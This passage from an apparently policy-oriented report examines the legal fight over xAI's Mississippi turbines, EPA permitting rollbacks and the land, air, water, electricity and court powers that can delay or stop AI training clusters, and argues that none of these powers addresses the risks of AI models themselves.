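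The department also argued that the military depends on Grok. A Pentagon official said that it was one of only three models suitable for critical work on Secret and Top Secret networks, and that in one operation it had enabled American forces to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The government argued that turning off the turbines would put such work at risk to enforce a permit that Mississippi did not think necessary. The department added that the executive branch, rather than a private group, should decide which violations of federal law are worth pursuing. Mississippi agreed and warned of an immediate disruption to its economy.

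Judge Brown rejected the department's motion on October 19. According to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, she did not consider national security relevant to the case. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* explains that she decided only whether the government could end a citizen's lawsuit on its own. Her ruling doesn't refute the policy argument, which is serious. If the country's rivals are building as fast as they can, a year of hearings does harm, and the people harmed may not be the ones who asked for them.

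Federal agencies have eased several rules to speed up construction. In May 2026 the EPA proposed letting companies start some work before they have an air permit, and said the change would support AI infrastructure. National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) explains that this early work would include the shells of buildings and certain foundations. In July, EPA (2026) issued guidance that its acid rain program does not apply to power plants with no connection to the public grid.

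Another proposal would end the federal requirement that states notify the public before issuing air permits for "minor" pollution sources. The EPA expects to finish the rule in 2027, according to Boston 25 News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark*. In response to critics, the agency says that states could keep their own notices and that emission standards would not change. An oil industry group quoted by S&P Global supports the plan, saying it would spare lower-emitting projects unnecessary paperwork.

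However, minor sources can be very large. In Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers* (2026), Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center explains that a big facility can qualify by agreeing to limit its emissions. SpaceX has applied to run 35 turbines, totaling about 748 megawatts, near the Port of Brownsville, Texas. The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) found that the filing caps nitrogen oxide emissions 1.14 tons below a federal threshold and lists an industry code for data processing. A local news site could work out from the filing what the turbines were probably for, but it might not have known to look without public notice.

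A company could tell the government about a planned cluster in a short form and start work the next day, so the notice proposal gives up warning for a fairly small gain in speed. The proposal on early construction has a different drawback, because officials will find it harder to refuse a permit once the shell is up.

### Powers to stop or change a cluster

No federal rule requires a company to get permission to build a training cluster in the United States. The powers that officials and citizens have used so far concern land, air, water and electricity.

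| Power | When it applies | What officials or judges consider | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-use permit | Before construction | Fit with the county plan, local effects, public opinion | Cochise County votes on December 9 |
| Air permit | Before turbines run, if officials think they need one | Emissions | In Memphis and Southaven the turbines ran first |
| Construction water permit | Before crews disturb the land | Runoff and pollution | Mississippi discovered the work months late |
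| Electricity agreement | Before the utility supplies power | Supply and costs for other customers | Arizona approved one for a project that Tucson had rejected |
| Court order | After an alleged violation | Whether the company broke the law | No ruling on a shutdown by the end of October |

Some of these powers could delay a cluster by months or even stop it, but none was designed to deal with the dangers of an AI model. A commission that can ask whether a data center will drain the local aquifer has no particular reason to ask how the owner protects a model's weights, and no staff who could judge the answer. If it required safety tests as a condition of a land-use permit, a court might well find the condition unrelated to land use. Refusing a permit over water or noise would block harmless training runs as well as dangerous ones.

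Public opinion is the only way wider concerns can affect the county's decision. *Elon Musk’s Colossus 3 AI data center faces Cochise County vote*, an opinion column in the Arizona Daily Star, quotes a county rule under which major public opposition may justify a recommendation to deny a permit. Residents who oppose the project because they fear advanced AI could therefore influence the vote. But this gives a say to only the few thousand people near the site, though the matter affects everyone else too, and those residents may reasonably care more about jobs or cranes.

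Companies can also move to another jurisdiction. Tucson's city council rejected a data center called Project Blue in 2025, but the developers still planned to build it on land outside the city. The state's utility regulator then approved an agreement to supply it with power. According to the Arizona Capitol Times' *ACC greenlights energy agreement for TEP to power Project Blue data center* (2025), the commissioners stressed that they were voting on the electricity and not on the project as a whole. xAI had to go only about a mile to put its turbines under a different state's regulator.

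Local permits are a better source of information. The application in Cochise County disclosed the size of the site, the number of buildings and the planned phases months before construction, and the public meeting revealed the company behind it. If a law required SpaceX to answer, a federal agency that read such filings could ask what the company intended to train there and who else would use the chips. Government customers have some leverage without a new law. For instance, the Pentagon could require notice of new clusters in its contracts for Grok, although a threat to cancel would be less convincing because the Pentagon depends on the model.

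Governments can best set conditions before a cluster opens, when refusing permission disrupts the least. Once it is open, customers and perhaps the military rely on it, as xAI and the Justice Department both argued in court. The permit in Cochise County would approve the use of the land, not a particular set of chips, so SpaceX might never have to ask the county again if it later replaced them with chips several times as fast.
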